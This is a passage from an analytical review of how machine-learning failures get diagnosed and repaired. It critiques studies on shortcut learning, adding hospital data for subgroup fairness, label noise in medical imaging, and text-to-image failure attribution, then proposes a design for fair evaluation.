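The diagnosis led to a large improvement, but images chosen without any diagnosis did better. Sarkar treats the last two rows as ideal references because they draw on balanced data like the test set. However, someone who can generate any image can also generate a balanced set. The targeted images may have done worse because the method, as described, repairs coverage with images that take all other factors from the biased training data. The 2,000 images with new orientations would then have repeated the link between shape and position.

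In the second experiment, a network had to outline objects in scenes. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines, rose from 0.948 to 0.998 with targeted images and the penalty, to 0.9995 with targeted images alone, and to 1.000 with random images. The penalty reduced the *F* for background complexity from 89.8 to 9.8, but the *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network stopped relying on one irrelevant factor and began to rely on another. But *F* is a ratio, so it can be large even when there is hardly any error left, and hardly any was left here.

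Sarkar classed background complexity as a shortcut, but the problem may instead have been a coverage failure. Every training scene had a plain background, so the network may have failed on other backgrounds because it had no examples of them.

### Adding intensive-care patients from other hospitals

A diagnosis of sparse sampling recommends more data, but the data an analyst can get may come from somewhere else. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with two collections of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. In eICU, they used 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, tested it on 400 others from the same hospital, and then added 1,000 training patients from another hospital. The table shows the average change in a logistic regression's accuracy, in percentage points,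 for the best, median and worst choice of added data:

| Added data | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median choice | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Three plausible rules for choosing which data to add did not reliably improve accuracy for a group. The rules were to choose data that raised the group's share of the training set, data that contained more of its members, or data in which its members resembled those at the target hospital. When only the group's own members were added, larger additions did not bring larger gains. The one exception was a neural network, for which all three rules worked for Black patients but not for the other groups.

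Chance may explain part of this. At one hospital, only 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven. A single changed prediction would then move the model's accuracy for Black patients by about 14 percentage points. Averaging over five rounds of testing reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

Tan and colleagues propose a different condition, that the added data should bring the model's average prediction for the group closer to the group's true average. They call the remaining difference the mean discrepancy:

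$$\text{discrepancy}=\left|\frac{\text{predicted positives}-\text{actual positives}}{\text{number of patients}}\right|\ \le\ 1-\text{accuracy}$$

If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 30 deaths, the discrepancy between the predicted and actual death rates is 0.2. At least 20 predictions must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent. Patients at another hospital may die at a different rate, and adding them to the training data can shift the model's predictions in the wrong direction even if they belong to the right group.

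In the experiments, accuracy tended to rise when the discrepancy fell. Some of this correlation is inevitable because the discrepancy limits the accuracy. A low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy, however. If the model predicts 10 deaths but picks the wrong 10 patients, the discrepancy is zero and accuracy is still only 80 per cent. Calculating the discrepancy also requires training a model with each candidate source and testing it on labelled patients from the group, and an analyst who has done that could simply compare the accuracies.

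### When wrong labels harm only one group

The effect of label noise can also depend on something other than the labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment first reported in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023). Using skin, eye and chest images, the researchers divided patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type. In one group, they relabelled a random 25 per cent of the diseased patients as healthy. They then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original ones, testing both on data with the original labels.

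They also measured how well a separate model could tell from the image which group a patient belonged to. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more the easier the groups were to tell apart.

The explanation starts from an identity. For an image *x*, an outcome *y* and groups *a*,

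$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\;p(a\mid x)$$

If the image reveals the group, *p(a | x)* is close to 1 for that group, and the model can learn a separate rule for it that reproduces its false labels. Otherwise, the model has to learn one rule for both groups, and the correct labels from the other group reduce the effect of the false ones.

Suppose a borderline image has a 0.6 probability of disease and a fifth of patients belong to the mislabelled group. If a quarter of the diseased patients in that group are marked healthy, the recorded probability there is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A model that recognises the group will therefore call the image healthy for its patients. A model that cannot recognise the group learns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.57 and correctly calls the image diseased. If the mislabelled group were much larger, this second model could be wrong for such images in both groups,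 and comparing the groups would not reveal the fault.

In this experiment, all the results above 0.9 came from chest X-rays and all those below from skin or eye images, so some other difference between the datasets could be responsible. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided the problem by using a single collection of mammograms. A model could identify the maker of the X-ray machine perfectly, but could not identify a group that the researchers had picked at random. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of the patients in the lower of two dense-tissue categories as not dense. The table shows the share of dense images in that group that the model detected:

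| Group with wrong labels | Share of all images | All labels clean | Wrong training labels only | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm machines | 3% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE machines | 8% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic machines | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When the validation labels were clean, wrong training labels did much more harm in the two small, recognisable groups than in the random one, as the theory predicts. The Hologic result comes from the validation data, which the researchers used to choose the threshold for calling an image dense. They set it to give 10 per cent false alarms. When the validation labels were wrong, many correct detections counted as false alarms, so the threshold rose and the model missed nearly half of the dense images.

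For Hologic, correcting only the validation labels would restore detection from 0.518 to 0.898, even with the training labels still wrong. For Fujifilm, detection would reach only 0.750 after the same repair, because the other machines largely determine the threshold. "Label noise" is the correct diagnosis for both, but it is not enough to determine which labels to correct first. An analyst who corrected all the labels at once would see a large improvement for Hologic and might wrongly attribute it to correcting the training labels.

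### Counting training examples for failed images

The inputs to text-to-image models are words, so an analyst can count how often they occur in the training data. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 758 things with 437 attributes to make prompts such as "wooden table", and had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw each one 25 times. A second model checked the pictures, and a prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80 per cent of the checks matched it. The search found 247,430 failures, including 162 prompts that named one of the 758 things without an attribute.

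The researchers then counted how often each thing or combination appeared in a random sample of one million training examples. They attributed a failure to scarce data if the thing or combination appeared less often than a chosen fraction of the average for prompts with the same number of attributes. A substantial share of the failures on single things met this criterion, and things that the model drew badly were rarer on average.

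However, a below-average count is weak evidence that scarcity caused a failure. If one item appears 910 times and nine others appear 10 times each, the average is 100 and nine of the ten are below it. Nearly any failure would then be attributed to scarcity, even if frequency had no effect. A useful comparison would be the share of successful prompts that also fall below the average.

Chen and colleagues warn that adding more data may not fully fix the failures they attribute to scarcity. The model also failed on some fairly common things, such as "badminton" and "sensor", perhaps because of poor data quality, the model's design or the difficulty of drawing them. The researchers did not retrain the model with more examples, so their attributions are untested.

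### What a fair test would look like

Nodet and George's retraining test is one of the few that measured whether a diagnostic score predicts which cases a repair will improve. Most comparisons under a fixed budget cover only one or two kinds of repair. *Slice Tuner* (2020) uses learning curves to decide how many new examples to buy for each slice, and achieved a lower loss than two rules that ignore the curves. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) found that spending part of a labelling budget on rechecking examples the model gets wrong was at least as good as the alternatives tested. Neither result shows whether a diagnosis can guide the choice between buying data, correcting labels, recording a feature and changing the model.

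Such a test has to measure the repaired model, because a method can find more errors than another but reduce them less. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) compared ways of choosing images to label for a model that detects objects. On driving scenes, choosing images with unusual internal representations collected 8,642 errors per 100 images. Their own method, which also estimates how much each kind of error matters, collected 8,320, but the model retrained on the images it chose was more accurate.

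The results also varied between runs. Over several rounds of labelling, Nakaya and colleagues' method did better than random choice in three of four settings and slightly worse in the fourth. It also needed 1,500 extra labelled images that did not count towards the budget, nearly half the number labelled in one round on the driving data. A comparison that gives each method the same number of labels should include them.

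A benchmark for satellite images offers a better model for the design. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) wrote down several hypotheses before running the experiments that tested them. They also decided in advance to treat results within 3 percentage points of each other as equivalent. They predicted that misaligned labels would do the most harm, but at equal label quality, randomly shifted labels did the least harm on all nine datasets. Because they had already written the prediction down, they could not adjust it to fit the result. They also planned to compare training on a quarter of the images with clean labels against training on all of them with faulty labels. The two options cost the same if a clean label is four times as expensive as a faulty one.

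A fair test of a diagnostic method could combine these elements:

1. Collect weak regions with different known causes, including some with two causes at once and some that look weak only by chance.
2. Have the method name the best repair for each region, and estimate the fall in error, before anyone tries a repair.
3. Carry out every repair at the same total cost, counting the cost of the diagnosis, and repeat each with several random seeds.
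4. Measure the error on fresh cases with independently checked outcomes, both in the region and elsewhere.

The score should reflect how much more error the recommended repair leaves than the best repair would. Suppose the error starts at 0.30 and the best repair reduces it to 0.18. If the recommended repair reduces it to 0.20, the difference is 0.02. If the recommended repair raises it to 0.34, the difference is 0.16. The method should also have to beat simple rules that need no diagnosis, such as always adding random balanced data, which worked best in Sarkar's experiment.
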